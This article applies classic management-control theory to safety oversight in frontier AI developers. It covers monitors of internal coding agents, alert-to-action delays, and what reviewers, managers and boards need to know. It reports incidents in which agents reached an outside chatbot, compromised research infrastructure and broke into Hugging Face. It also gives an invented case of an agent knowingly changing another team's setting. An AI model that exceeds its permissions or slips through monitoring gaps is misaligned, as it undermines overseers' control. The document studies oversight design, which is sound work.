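# Information flows for safety oversight inside frontier AI developers

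## The three levels of control in a frontier AI developer

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. People at three levels of the company share the work of keeping its models within safety limits while it builds and uses them. The board and top executives decide which risks the company will accept. Managers make sure that teams and computing resources stay within those decisions. Engineers, helped by automated checks, handle individual pieces of work. Each group needs information that another group holds, so safety depends partly on how information passes between them.

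The three levels have different responsibilities even for a routine coding task. Suppose an engineer asks an AI agent (an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools) to speed up the program that launches the company's training runs. The agent reads the existing code, edits several files, runs the tests and proposes a change. The engineer and any colleague who reviews the code are responsible for whether the change is correct and whether the agent kept to its permissions. A monitor, an automated system that is often itself an AI model, helps them by reading the session transcript and flagging suspicious conduct. A research or security manager is responsible for which agents may access the training code, whether monitors cover every such session, and whether there are enough people to review the flags. The chief executive and the board will probably never hear of this change, but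 they are responsible for the policy that lets agents edit training code, the level of risk at which that permission ends, and the funding for the checks.

Suppose the change contains a fault that weakens a safety test, and neither the engineer nor anyone else notices. The mistake may also have causes at higher levels. A manager may have cut the time for review, and the executives may have set a release date that left the manager little choice.

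### Anthony's categories

Robert Anthony of Harvard Business School set out this way of dividing an organisation in his 1965 book *Planning and Control Systems*. Gorry and Morton quoted his definitions in *A Framework for Management Information Systems* (1971) when they tried to explain why so few computer systems had been useful to senior managers.

Anthony defined strategic planning as "the process of deciding on objectives of the organization". It also covers changes to the objectives, the resources for reaching them, and the policies for acquiring and using those resources. He defined management control as "the process by which managers assure that resources are being used effectively and efficiently" to meet the objectives, and operational control as "the process of assuring specific tasks are carried out effectively and efficiently".

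Applied to safety in an AI company, Anthony's three levels become strategic control (setting safety goals, risk limits and resources), managerial control (keeping teams and resources within those goals and limits) and task-level control (ensuring that a single code change or agent session is correct and safe). Anthony's scheme concerns efficiency rather than danger, but its division of labour applies to safety with little adjustment.

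One part of Anthony's scheme carries over less well. Gorry and Morton observe that operational control leaves far less to judgement than management control does, because managers have already set the tasks, goals and resources. That is true of machining a part to a drawing, but not obviously true of an agent that is given a goal ("make this faster") and left to choose how to reach it. Gorry and Morton offer a way round this by borrowing a distinction from the decision theorist Herbert Simon. Structured decisions have a settled procedure, such as reordering stock when it falls below a known level, while unstructured ones call for judgement. Anthony sorts activities by their purpose and Simon by how people solve the problem, so reviewing an agent's code can belong to task-level control and still call for judgement.

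Gorry and Morton admit that the boundaries between the categories are often unclear, and they report that Anthony admitted it too. The names have also changed. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, cite a 1964 text in which Anthony called the lowest level "technical control". Later writers prefer to speak of strategic, tactical and operational decisions. In an AI company, unclear boundaries can make it hard to tell who should make a decision. For example, permission for an agent to launch training runs unasked may look like a setting in a configuration file, but it could equally be a rule that a manager should make for a whole team or, if the model is capable enough, a risk that only the board should accept.

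### The control loop

Control at every level involves a cycle of observing a process, comparing it with a standard and acting on the difference. Chin and colleagues take a four-part version from a management control textbook by Anthony and Vijay Govindarajan. A detector measures what is happening, an assessor compares the measurement with what should be happening, an effector changes behaviour if the comparison shows a need, and a communications network carries information between them. In a heated room, these are the thermometer, the comparison with the chosen temperature, the heater and the wiring. A person sets the temperature from outside this cycle, and in a company the standard for one cycle usually comes from the level above.

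The response to an incident at OpenAI shows how long a task-level loop can take. The company disclosed in September 2026 that one of its agents had reached an outside chatbot. According to Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, the monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and the run ended two and a half hours after that. The monitor was the detector and first assessor, the reviewer was the second assessor, the alert was the communications network, and the shutdown was the effector. Every part of the loop worked, but most of the delay came after human review began. Pistillo and colleagues infer from company documents that reviewers have 30 minutes either to dismiss a flag as false or to pause the agent, and that a fair number of cases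 take much longer.

OpenAI also used a managerial loop that summer. *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's account of how agents contribute to its research, describes its response on 20 July to the discovery that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that hosts the computing environments for training, then restored it under much tighter restrictions. On 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have "critical" cyber capabilities. "Critical" is a threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for, which limits it sets and who decides. OpenAI then allowed Astra to run only in higher-security environments. In Astra's case, the detector was test evidence, the standard was the framework's threshold, and the effector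 was a rule about where a model may run.

OpenAI also measured how computing allocations changed in the week after the August rule. In the training workloads it analysed, the allocation for Astra-class models, which the rule targeted, fell by 59.2 percent. The allocation for other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the drop. It matters a good deal what the detector measures, because the total hardly changed and a manager who watched only total computing use would have concluded that nothing had happened.

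In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's response looks like strategic control. It paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also raised its standards, and now asks for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. This decision changed the standard that reviewers and managers will apply from then on, while a reviewer who stops a run only applies the existing one. OpenAI does not name the person or body behind any of these steps, so their level of control is judged here by the kind of decision rather than the rank of whoever made it.

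Control loops at higher levels mostly act on other loops. Chin and colleagues use the example of a delivery company, which sets routes, schedules and bonuses while its drivers steer the lorries. Managers in an AI company likewise work through permissions, staffing and incentives. A loop must also run often enough to keep up with what it controls, however powerful it is. A board that meets a few times a year can set a limit on risk, but it cannot stop a session that will be over in an hour.

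### Oversight and control

People often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) argues that this is harmful because laws and standards require "human oversight" of AI without defining what qualifies.

Manheim and Homewood start from company boards, summarising a 2017 study by Cullen and Brennan. The study found that some definitions treat control, monitoring and oversight as interchangeable, and concluded that a board cannot do all three. For control, it adopted an older definition: "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". Someone in control both observes and can act directly, whereas an overseer observes others' work indirectly, without doing it, and may or may not step in afterwards.

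Manheim and Homewood apply this to AI and emphasize timing. In their account, control happens before or during the system's operation, through technical or day-to-day management methods, and aims to prevent failure. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to detect failures, repair them or give people reasons to avoid the next one. Oversight can therefore prevent harm only through some form of control. A monitor that blocks an agent's action before it happens is a control. If the monitor reads the transcript an hour later, it is a form of oversight, and it prevents further harm only if somebody who sees the flag can stop the agent.

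This distinction is not as firm as it sounds. Manheim and Homewood themselves give the example of a factory line with a quality inspector at the end. It can be described as an automated process with separate oversight or as a single system that includes a human, and they let management choose, provided it documents the choice. The distinction is still useful for asking what any safety arrangement can stop and how soon.

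Manheim and Homewood also differ from Anthony in excluding governance from control, so on their usage a board only oversees. Cullen and Brennan's definition suits an AI developer better. A board that can forbid a release or dismiss the chief executive has the capacity to terminate action, and in that sense exercises strategic control, even though it learns nearly everything second-hand. Most of its ordinary work is still oversight. Manheim and Homewood note that overseeing an organisation includes making sure that its internal controls are well designed and working, and that this requires a sufficient understanding of what is being overseen.

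### Who does what

Titles differ between companies, but the usual arrangement is roughly this.

| Level | Typical roles | What they settle |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic control | Board of directors, chief executive | Safety goals, limits on risk, resources, and whether to go ahead when a model approaches a limit |
| Managerial control | Officer or committee responsible for safety, heads of research and security | Whether teams keep to the limits, which agents get which permissions, how far monitoring reaches |
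| Task-level control | Engineers, code reviewers, staff who examine flags, monitors | Whether one change or one agent session is correct and safe, and whether to stop it |

Real companies do not fit the rows exactly. Pistillo and colleagues find that the most consequential decisions to proceed or stop still rest with senior people, and they list Responsible Scaling Officers (a title from Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy), chief scientists, chief executives, and safety and security committees. These roles span the strategic and managerial rows. A chief executive may help to set a limit and later approve the release that tests it. A safety committee's independence depends on whether it reports to the board or to the chief executive.

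The monitor is also hard to place in the table, because it does a reviewer's work but cannot be held accountable for it. A person has to choose how suspicious a transcript must be before the monitor flags it, and that choice belongs to managerial control, even if an engineer makes it while setting up the software.

### Internal deployment and the agents' share of the work

The agent in the opening example works inside the company that built it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. Unlike a prototype, the system is in real use.

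Kwon and Casper argue that such systems often run with fewer safeguards and wider powers than the versions on sale. Staff may use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. An internal agent may read the company's private code, write experimental code, launch training runs and call on other AI systems. Internal use doesn't produce the user complaints, independent research and press coverage that a product on the market does, so if the company's own detectors miss something, usually nobody else will notice.

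Agents now do a large amount of work inside frontier AI developers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the making of a frontier model into engineering and research, and agents have progressed further in engineering. Pistillo and colleagues collect the newest figures, nearly all of which come from the companies themselves. As of November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time.

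OpenAI measures its use of agents in agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of an agent's running time. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. The news site Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la...* (2026) reports that the figure had reached 5.7 by OpenAI's follow-up report of 18 November, eleven times the May level. Infobae gives that figure per researcher per calendar day, while Pistillo and colleagues give it per human workday, so the comparison with August is rough. On either measure, the increase since August is well over half.

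OpenAI's estimates of success, again as Infobae reports them, are more informative about results than running time is. The share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI warns that part of the gain may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. Success also varied widely by type of task. Agents handled without help 79 percent of assignments to monitor training runs, but only 25 percent of those to write code for inference systems, which run finished models.

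Engineers face pressure to delegate more to AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Claude sessions spend around 80 percent of their time waiting for human input, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. As engineers delegate more, their job comes to involve a fair amount of managing, because they assign work to several agents and check the results. Infobae reports that two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times.

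Anthropic says that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. On the scale Anthropic uses, an AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct its course and approve the output. The figure therefore does not support the conclusion Pistillo and colleagues draw from it in their summary, that companies are increasingly handing over high-level decisions such as safety assessments and deployment. Later in the same report, they call decision-making the least advanced part of the handover. OpenAI likewise said in September that people set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

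Still, humans can be left with only a small role. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and the only meaningful role for humans was to set the direction. Anthropic is considering a rule that would reserve certain decisions for human review and approval as agents take on more of the work. It has not yet said which decisions.

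## What safety information each level needs

Reserving a decision for people helps only if they have the information they need to make it. A reviewer deciding whether to stop an agent needs the session transcript, but a board deciding whether agents should edit training code at all would learn little from session transcripts, however many it read. Gorry and Morton worked out what information each of Anthony's three categories requires.

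### How the needs differ

Information can be compared on seven dimensions: its source, the range of subjects it covers, its level of aggregation (how much it condenses detailed records into a few totals or judgements), whether it concerns the past or the future, how recent it is, how accurate it must be, and how often people use it.

For operational control, a clerk who reorders parts constantly needs detailed, accurate and current figures on a narrow subject, nearly all from inside the company. For strategic planning, directors choosing the company's aims need predictions and aggregate information on many subjects, much of it from outside. They use it infrequently, and Gorry and Morton think it need not be very accurate. It can usually be older, too, so last year's market figures may do for a five-year plan. The information needed for management control falls between these two, though managers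 also get an important part of theirs by talking to people.

According to Gorry and Morton, the directors' information differs in character from the clerk's, and the difference is "not simply a matter of aggregation." For example, directors may need to know a competitor's plans, which they can't learn by adding up stock movements.

Gorry and Morton were arguing against the "total systems approach". Some of its supporters wanted to link all of a company's computer systems tightly and base them on the detailed data used to control daily operations. Gorry and Morton objected that companies never finish their operational systems, so senior managers would wait indefinitely if their help had to come afterwards. They also thought that senior managers often have no use for totals of operating data, and that when they do, a sample is usually cheaper. Their example of wasted effort was adding up detailed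 accounting records to forecast five years of sales. They concluded that it seldom if ever makes sense to connect managers at the upper two levels directly to the mass of operating data.

### Tests of the account

The empirical support is thin. *An Empirical Study of a Framework for Information Systems* (1974) covers 20 major computer systems in seven manufacturing firms in the San Francisco Bay Area. The systems fitted Anthony's description of the levels but had little effect on top management.

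*An experimental validation of the Gorry and Scott Morton framework* (1989) reports a more direct test, a laboratory experiment with MBA students. (Scott Morton is Morton's full surname.) The results firmly supported the 1971 account of the direction in which the attributes of information vary between types of system. Whether the students could tell the attributes apart depended partly on how the information was presented and partly on their field dependency, a psychological trait that makes it harder to separate a detail from its surroundings.

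So the experiment supports the direction of the differences, but it doesn't show that managers decide better when they receive the recommended kind of information. Students may also be poor stand-ins for managers. Hughes and Gibson (1991) note in *Students as Surrogates for Managers in a Decision-making Environment* that researchers often question using students this way, and that studies of attitudes suggest the two groups differ, although some research finds they respond similarly when making decisions.

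Even the list of dimensions is unsettled. Swanson (1985), in *A Note on Information Attributes*, reviewed the attributes that textbooks assign to information and found neither a complete list nor an accepted theory that could supply one. It's safer to use the seven dimensions as a checklist than as a theory. The 1989 result suggests that safety reports should state a figure's age and the confidence behind it separately, because readers may not infer either from the presentation.

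### The three levels in an AI developer

For a frontier AI developer, the checklist gives roughly the following. The entries on age and frequency are rough judgements.

| | Task-level control | Managerial control | Strategic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | Accept or reject a change; let an agent continue or stop it | Alter permissions, staffing or monitoring | Set a limit on risk; proceed or pause |
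| Contents | Transcripts, code changes, flags, permissions | Monitoring coverage, time from alert to action, open exceptions, reviewer workload | Distance from risk limits, strength and gaps of the evidence, dissent, outside threats, options to stop |
| Source | The session itself | Records of many sessions; talks with teams | Managers, independent testers, other companies, governments |
| Period | This session | Recent weeks, and the trend | The coming months and the next model |
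| Acceptable age | Minutes | Days | Weeks, except in an emergency |
| Accuracy | Exact | Enough to show a trend | Enough to tell which side of a limit the company is on |
| Use | Constant | Daily or weekly | At planned reviews, and whenever a limit is near |

OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents produces task-level information. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, the monitor reads the agents' tool use and internal reasoning. It reviews sessions within 30 minutes after they end, gives any problem a category and severity, and alerts the teams that investigate.

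A half-hour delay can still be too long for some task-level decisions. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied hazard-analysis methods from other safety-critical industries to a generic AI developer reconstructed from public documents. They point out that a monitor that runs after the session may deliver its score after a reviewer has merged the code. They also expect reviewers to rely on the agent's explanation, because it arrives with the code and even a careful reader tends to check the code against it. A reviewer should therefore be able to see the code changes and the agent's permissions before reading the agent's explanation.

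For managers, Carlucci and colleagues suggest measures that show whether controls still work as the company changes. These include the share of agent activity that monitors cover, the time from alert to intervention, the volume of agent-written code relative to reviewers' capacity, and the number and age of exceptions to permissions. The age of exceptions matters because controls can weaken through steps that each look sensible. For example, a team grants one more exception, someone removes a monitoring rule that has never caught anything, and the review requirements stay the same while the amount of code grows. Code reviewers judge one change at a time, so they won't see the combined effect. A monitor tuned to one model can also become unreliable as soon as a new model replaces it, so managers need to know which model the monitor was last tested on.

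At the strategic level, "distance from risk limits" needs a definition. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) provides one with three linked quantities. A risk tolerance is the level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed. A key risk indicator is a measurable stand-in for the danger, usually a model's score on a test, and a key control indicator is a measurable stand-in for how well the safeguards work. Once the risk indicator crosses its threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching threshold, or development stops.

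In an invented example from Campos and colleagues, a developer whose model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises, needs a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent. The board would want to know how close the model is to 60 percent and whether security has reached the required level. Campos and colleagues also want developers to track indicators outside the company that internal transcripts would not contain, such as growing criminal use of language models.

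Dissent is on the list because bad news tends not to reach the top. Campos and colleagues warn that incentives to report good results at each level can leave senior management with only a small fraction of the information relevant to risk. The options to stop are on the list because a company may not have settled them. Carlucci and colleagues found that the public record names someone who may widen a deployment but no one who may narrow it, and that it describes the power to pause without identifying who holds it. The companies may have settled this internally, but a board should know who holds these powers before it has to act.

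### One event, three records

Suppose an engineer asks an agent to repair a failing test and permits it to edit one part of the codebase. The agent traces the fault to a setting in another team's system. It changes the setting and reports that the test passes. The monitor flags the session. The reviewer needs a record like this one, in which all the details are invented:

> The agent's session ran from 14:05 to 14:50. Its task was to repair one failing test, and it had permission to edit the data-loading code. It edited that code and, at 14:40, also changed a setting that belongs to the storage team. The agent noted in its reasoning that the setting was outside the task. It had access through a permission exception from March. The monitor flagged the session at 15:10. A reviewer opened it at 15:35 and restored the setting at 15:50. Two training jobs used the changed setting in the meantime.

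The reviewer can repair the damage with this and knows which jobs to check. The research manager, who is responsible for thousands of sessions, should meet the same event inside a weekly report:

> Agents acted outside their permitted scope in 4 of 50,000 monitored sessions, up from 3 last week. Monitors covered 92 percent of all sessions. The median time from flag to action was 40 minutes and the longest was six hours. Three of the four cases involved the same permission exception, which was meant to last two weeks but has been open since March. Reviewers now handle 60 flags a day each, up from 35 in spring.

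The count doesn't distinguish an agent that misread its instructions from one that noted the limit and crossed it, although the difference matters a lot for judging the model. The manager also no longer sees the two affected training jobs. But the manager has gained facts that were in no transcript. Sessions without a monitor produce no flags, so nobody could discover the unmonitored 8 percent, about 4,300 sessions, by adding up flags. This is a small example of Gorry and Morton's point about the character of information. The manager can now close the exception and ask for more reviewers.

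The board needs a different record again:

> Agents with access to training systems sometimes exceed their permissions. Known cases are rare, and reviewers reversed all of them. However, 8 percent of sessions have no monitor, and nobody has tested the monitor on the current model. In one case the agent's reasoning showed that it knew the limit. The head of security wants to withdraw this access until monitoring is complete. The head of research thinks tighter permissions are enough. Two other developers have reported similar events. Withdrawing access would take a day and delay the next model by about three weeks. Either the chief executive or the head of security can order it.

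The board does not see the response times, the stale exception or the pressure on reviewers. This is mostly appropriate, since closing a permission exception is not the board's job. It is less clear whether the board should go without information on the reviewers' workload, which has risen by more than two thirds since spring. If a hiring limit that the board approved caused the rise, the board cannot see an effect of its own decision.

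The sentence about what the agent knew is in the reviewer's and the board's records, but not in the manager's. A board report compiled from the weekly figures would have omitted it. It could reach the board only if someone who had read the transcript, such as the reviewer, saw that it mattered and passed it on separately.

### Ackoff's objection

A table of needs can easily become a reason to send everyone more reports. Ackoff (1967), in *Management Misinformation Systems*, argued that managers lack some relevant information but suffer more from an excess of irrelevant information, which designers of information systems had failed to recognize. He had seen a daily stock report of about 600 pages circulated to managers, and by his count he received 43 hours' worth of unsolicited reading each week. He thought an information system should above all filter and condense. Gorry and Morton cite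 him and partly agree, since they think most managers need better ways to understand their information more than they need additional information. The users in *An Empirical Study of a Framework for Information Systems* also reacted strongly against large numbers of computer-produced reports.

Ackoff also tested how shortening an article affects what readers learn from it. Experts picked four good and four poor articles from his field. Writers cut each one to two thirds and to one third of its length, only by deleting words, and also wrote an abstract. Graduate students then read one of the versions and took an examination set by the article's author. For the good articles, scores held up at one third of the length but dropped for students who had read only the abstract. For the poor articles, the abstract produced the highest scores. Each version had only two readers, and Ackoff called the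 sample too small for general conclusions. Still, the board's record above is closer to an abstract than to a shortened text, so one would expect it to lose the most if the underlying material is good.

His objection doesn't apply to most of the table, because each item bears on a decision its reader can make. It would rule out including the total number of flags or a bundle of sample transcripts in a board report. The "Outside threats" entry is the most likely to grow into a weekly digest of AI news, so it should cover only events that might change a limit or a safeguard.

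Ackoff's remedy is harder to apply than his diagnosis. He argues that nobody can specify the information a decision needs without first building and testing a model that explains the decision and the process behind it. He thought it a mistake to ask managers what they want to know, because the less they understand a process, the more variables they ask for. Market researchers at an oil company collected about seventy variables from managers to predict petrol sales at new service stations, added half as many again, and kept about 35. Another team predicted sales better with a model based on traffic flow alone, then explained sales by how much time customers felt they lost by stopping.

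Nobody has found an equivalent of traffic flow for AI agents, and there may not be one. A filter built on a poor understanding of why agents exceed their permissions may discard the details needed to correct it. For decisions without an adequate model, Ackoff advised research, or informed guesswork where research would be too slow or expensive. He wanted managers always to record the outcome they expected and compare it with what happened. A board can easily do this when it allows agents to edit training code, by writing down how many out-of-scope actions it expects in the next quarter. If the actual number is ten times higher, the board learns about its own judgement as well as about the agents.

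Ackoff's last warning was that managers must be able to check the information system itself. A board chairman asked him whether a division should replace a computerised stock system that was about a year old with equipment costing several times as much. Ackoff asked for a list of about thirty overstocked parts and plotted their stock levels by hand from old daily reports. For more than half of them, the program had mixed up the maximum stock level and the reorder level. The system was costing almost $150,000 a month more than the manual one it had replaced, and the managers had felt too incompetent to ask the obvious questions.

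This limits how far a company should separate its board from operating data. The evidence of the fault had been in the system's daily reports all along, but nobody noticed it until Ackoff tracked individual parts over time. Gorry and Morton are right that directors shouldn't work from transcripts, but someone acting for the board must be able to pull thirty transcripts and compare them with what the board has been told.

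### Accuracy and rare events

The 1971 account is most doubtful for safety where it says that strategic information need not be very accurate, though that claim has some support for ordinary business. *The Use of System Dynamics to Measure the Value of Information* (Augustine and Clark, 1990) simulated a manufacturing firm, based on an average American can maker, and made the information behind its decisions worse, for example by adding random noise of up to 20 percent and delays of up to 13 weeks. In 37 runs of 200 simulated weeks each, poor information harmed the firm least at the strategic level and most at the operational level. Late information for strategic decisions did the least harm of all.

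But Augustine and Clark measured harm by profit, cost and efficiency. Random errors partly cancel out over 200 weeks, and a can maker that buys too much steel this quarter can buy less in the next. Errors in safety reports are more likely to be in the same direction, because people hold back bad news and unnoticed events are missing from every total. Some accidents also can't be undone.

Even so, rough information is often enough when the cautious choice has little downside or can be reversed, but it is a much weaker basis for going ahead. For example, OpenAI restricted where Astra could run because preliminary evidence suggested the model might have critical cyber capabilities. A more exact estimate would have added little, since OpenAI could relax the restriction later if the evidence turned out to be wrong.

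A correct report of zero serious cases can still mislead. If each session has the same small chance *p* of containing a serious case, the probability of finding none in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 50,000 clean sessions, the true rate could still be as high as 6 in 100,000 at the usual 95 percent confidence. For a company that runs a million sessions a month, that would mean 60 serious cases a month. This calculation assumes that monitors catch every case, and the upper limit doubles if they catch only half.

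Sampling, which Gorry and Morton prefer, works for common problems, such as careless code review, but is likely to miss rare ones. If one session in 100,000 contains the decisive event, a random sample of 1,000 sessions has about a 1 percent chance of including it. The company therefore has to monitor every session it can and tell the board which ones it can't.

Aviation and nuclear engineers calculate the risk of disasters that are too rare to measure by observation. Campos and colleagues cite the American aviation standard of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Engineers trace the chains of failures that could lead to an accident and estimate the probability of each step. Campos and colleagues want AI developers to do the same, though they admit that the links between capabilities and risk are still hard to quantify.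 Carlucci and colleagues think the method fails at every stage for loss of control over AI, because there is no established way to divide the path to disaster into steps, no past catastrophe to count, and no mature test of how inclined a model is to misbehave.

If they are right, a board that asks for the probability of losing control of its agents will get a number based on very little evidence. The board can still make sensible decisions if it has a wide range and a plain statement of what nobody has tested. Besides averages, it needs individual reports of some events, such as any case in which an agent knowingly crossed a limit or interfered with a monitor. The list of such events has to be short, because directors who get forty reports a month will soon skim them, as Ackoff's managers presumably skimmed their 600 pages.

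## How the three levels can be kept separate

A board that sees only a short list of events depends on the people below it to settle everything else. Managers call this management by exception. The upper level sets a standard, and the lower level acts as it thinks best within that standard and refers up only cases outside it. For example, a head of research might let reviewers close any flag themselves unless the agent touched another team's systems or interfered with a monitor.

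The most obvious gain is that people have less to monitor. *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms* (Ouchi, 1979) describes the parts division of a large company, where 22 people bought about 100,000 different items a year from about 3,000 manufacturers. The purchasing agents asked three or four manufacturers to quote for each item, then chose by price and the supplier's record. They mostly didn't need to know how well a supplier ran its factory, because competition had already set a fair price. The warehouse that stored and shipped the items employed about 1,400 people, and the foremen there had to watch how the workers did their jobs.

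Ouchi attributes the contrast to the cheaper form of control. His staff numbers are weak evidence for that, since packing takes many workers however they are supervised, and the purchasing department had more managers per employee than the warehouse. Better evidence is that 22 people could control 3,000 suppliers by comparing offers and sampling deliveries.

Separation also saves time, because a reviewer who is authorized to stop an agent doesn't have to find an executive first. And it gives each level some independence. A team can change its methods without asking for permission, and directors who took no part in a decision have less reason to defend it later.

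The weak point is that when no exceptions arrive, the upper level can't tell whether the lower level had none, missed them or kept them to itself. It therefore has to test the reporting from time to time, for instance by planting a harmless case that should reach it.

### What a rule can settle

Someone has to decide in advance which cases the lower level may settle. Simon's distinction between "programmed" (structured) and "nonprogrammed" (unstructured) decisions helps with this. In the 1960 definitions that Gorry and Morton quote, a decision can also count as nonprogrammed because it is important enough to deserve individual treatment. Simon regarded the two kinds as the ends of a continuum.

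He also divided decision-making into three phases. "Intelligence" means searching for conditions that call for a decision, "design" means working out possible courses of action, and "choice" means selecting one. All three can follow formulas when a computer reorders stock.

Management by exception needs less structure than that. Only the intelligence phase needs a clear rule, because the lower level has to recognise exceptions, while the people above can use their judgement about what to do. For example, reviewers can tell from the permission records that an agent edited another team's files, even if nobody has a procedure for responding. But if the rule is "report anything worrying", each reviewer has to decide what is worrying, and what the manager hears will depend on who was on duty.

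No set of rules covers every event. Ouchi suggests that a company can write a fairly small set that covers 90 percent of them and leave the other 10 percent to people with authority. This works only if employees accept that a superior may tell them what to do when no rule applies.

The real share of exceptions depends on how uncertain the work is. The organisation theorist Jay Galbraith based his account of company structure on this point in *Organization Design: An Information Processing View* (1974). The less people know about a task before they start, the more they have to find out and decide as they work. They then refer more exceptions to their managers, until the managers can't keep up.

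Suppose a team makes 1,000 decisions a week and its manager can handle 120 exceptions. If the rules cover 90 percent of decisions, the manager gets 100 exceptions and can handle them all. If a new model changes the work so that the rules cover only 80 percent, the number of exceptions doubles to 200, and 80 of them have to wait or get a hasty answer each week.

Galbraith thought a company in this position could reduce the need for decisions from above, either by allowing more time and spare resources or by giving each team everything it needs to finish a job alone. It could also handle more information, through better reporting systems or direct contact between teams. If it did none of these, its performance standards would slip by default. For an AI developer, that would be harmless if it meant late work, but worse if it meant reviewers approving exceptions they hadn't read.

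### Behaviour, output and shared values

Ouchi argues that managers can measure essentially two things, what people do and what results from it. Which one they can use depends on how well they understand how the work produces its result and whether they can measure that result. He combines the two conditions in a table with an example for each case.

| | Managers fully understand how the work produces its result | Managers understand this only partly |
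|---|---|---|
| They can measure the result well | Control by behaviour or by output (Apollo moon programme) | Control by output (women's fashion boutique) |
| They cannot measure the result well | Control by behaviour (tin-can factory) | Control by shared values, or "clan" control (research laboratory) |

In the tin-can factory, the cans will be good if every worker and machine follows the right steps, so a supervisor can watch the steps and ignore the cans. The example is a little odd because cans are easy to inspect. Nobody can write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but a boutique can measure each buyer's sales, stock turnover and markdowns.

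The Apollo engineers could specify every step and could also see whether the capsule came back, so they could either monitor the steps or check the result. Ouchi expects an organisation with this choice to use the cheaper method. But a single failure would have been so serious that Apollo had hundreds of ground controllers monitoring every step.

A research laboratory can use neither method, because no rules of behaviour lead reliably to discoveries and people may take ten to fifty years to appreciate a discovery fully. Laboratories therefore select people whose long training has taught them the right values, then reinforce those values through seminars, conferences and publication.

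Output control separates the levels best, because the people above need to know only the result, not the method. Behaviour control takes more contact, although a company can leave the monitoring to supervisors who apply written rules. Clan control needs hardly any reports, but the upper level gets almost no warning of problems. Ouchi notes that evaluation in a clan is subtle and slow, so the group can drift far off course before anyone corrects it. Growth, turnover and specialisation also weaken shared values, which is a problem for a laboratory that is hiring quickly.

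The Apollo case matters most for safety. A disaster is easy to measure, but only once it is too late to prevent. If a failure would be catastrophic, output control has to use an earlier output, such as a test result before release, or, if there is none, somebody has to watch the process. An AI agent's work can fall in the same cell as the research laboratory if reviewers can neither follow its method nor fully check its result.

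Ouchi's general rule is that people who work together must be able either to trust each other or to monitor each other closely. The more employees' goals differ, the more precisely a company must be able to evaluate their performance. But obvious surveillance offends people, who then comply without enthusiasm and need even more supervision. Ouchi supports this with examples and other people's research but doesn't test the table himself, so the table is better for asking questions about a department than for predicting how well its controls will work.

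### Warnings that pass through several levels

Exceptions help only if they arrive. Suppose a reviewer notices something that the board should know, and the warning has to pass through a team leader, the head of research and the chief executive. If each of them passes it on with some probability *p*, the chance that it reaches the board is

*P* = *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × *p*<sub>3</sub>

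If the person at each of the three levels passes on 80 percent of the warnings they receive, an illustrative figure, *P* is about 0.51 and almost half of all warnings are lost. To deliver 90 percent of warnings, each person would have to pass on nearly 97 percent. Removing one level would raise *P* to 0.64.

This assumes that every warning has the same chance of being passed on, which is probably wrong. Suppose half the warnings are glaring and always get through, while each level passes on only 60 percent of the ambiguous ones. The team leader still passes on 80 percent overall, and 61 percent now reach the board, but only 22 percent of the ambiguous ones do. The board would keep hearing about glaring cases and could easily conclude that the reporting works.

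The economist Oliver Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, used the same multiplication to explain why firms cannot grow without limit. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) sets out his model. If each subordinate effectively carries out a fraction *a* of a superior's intentions, the fraction that survives from top to bottom of a firm with *n* levels is *a*<sup>*n*−1</sup>. In an example with unequal steps, 90 percent of a senior manager's instructions reach a junior manager correctly and 95 percent of those reach the worker correctly, so 85.5 percent survive.

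In Williamson's account, instructions lose detail on the way down and information gets worse on the way up, even if everyone wants the same thing. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people passed on a text or a drawing one after another. In one series, eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing, and an owl ended up as a recognisable cat. Participants were often satisfied that they had passed on everything important. A warning can therefore reach the board after losing its meaning, a possibility the pass-on model leaves out.

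Marris and Mueller disputed Williamson's assumption that losses multiply along the chain. They argued in 1980 that errors grow only in proportion to the chain's length, and that effective monitoring can reduce them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that monitoring cannot make a copy more accurate than its original. That is true, but a manager who can open the original transcript can correct a garbled summary of it, so losses need not multiply.

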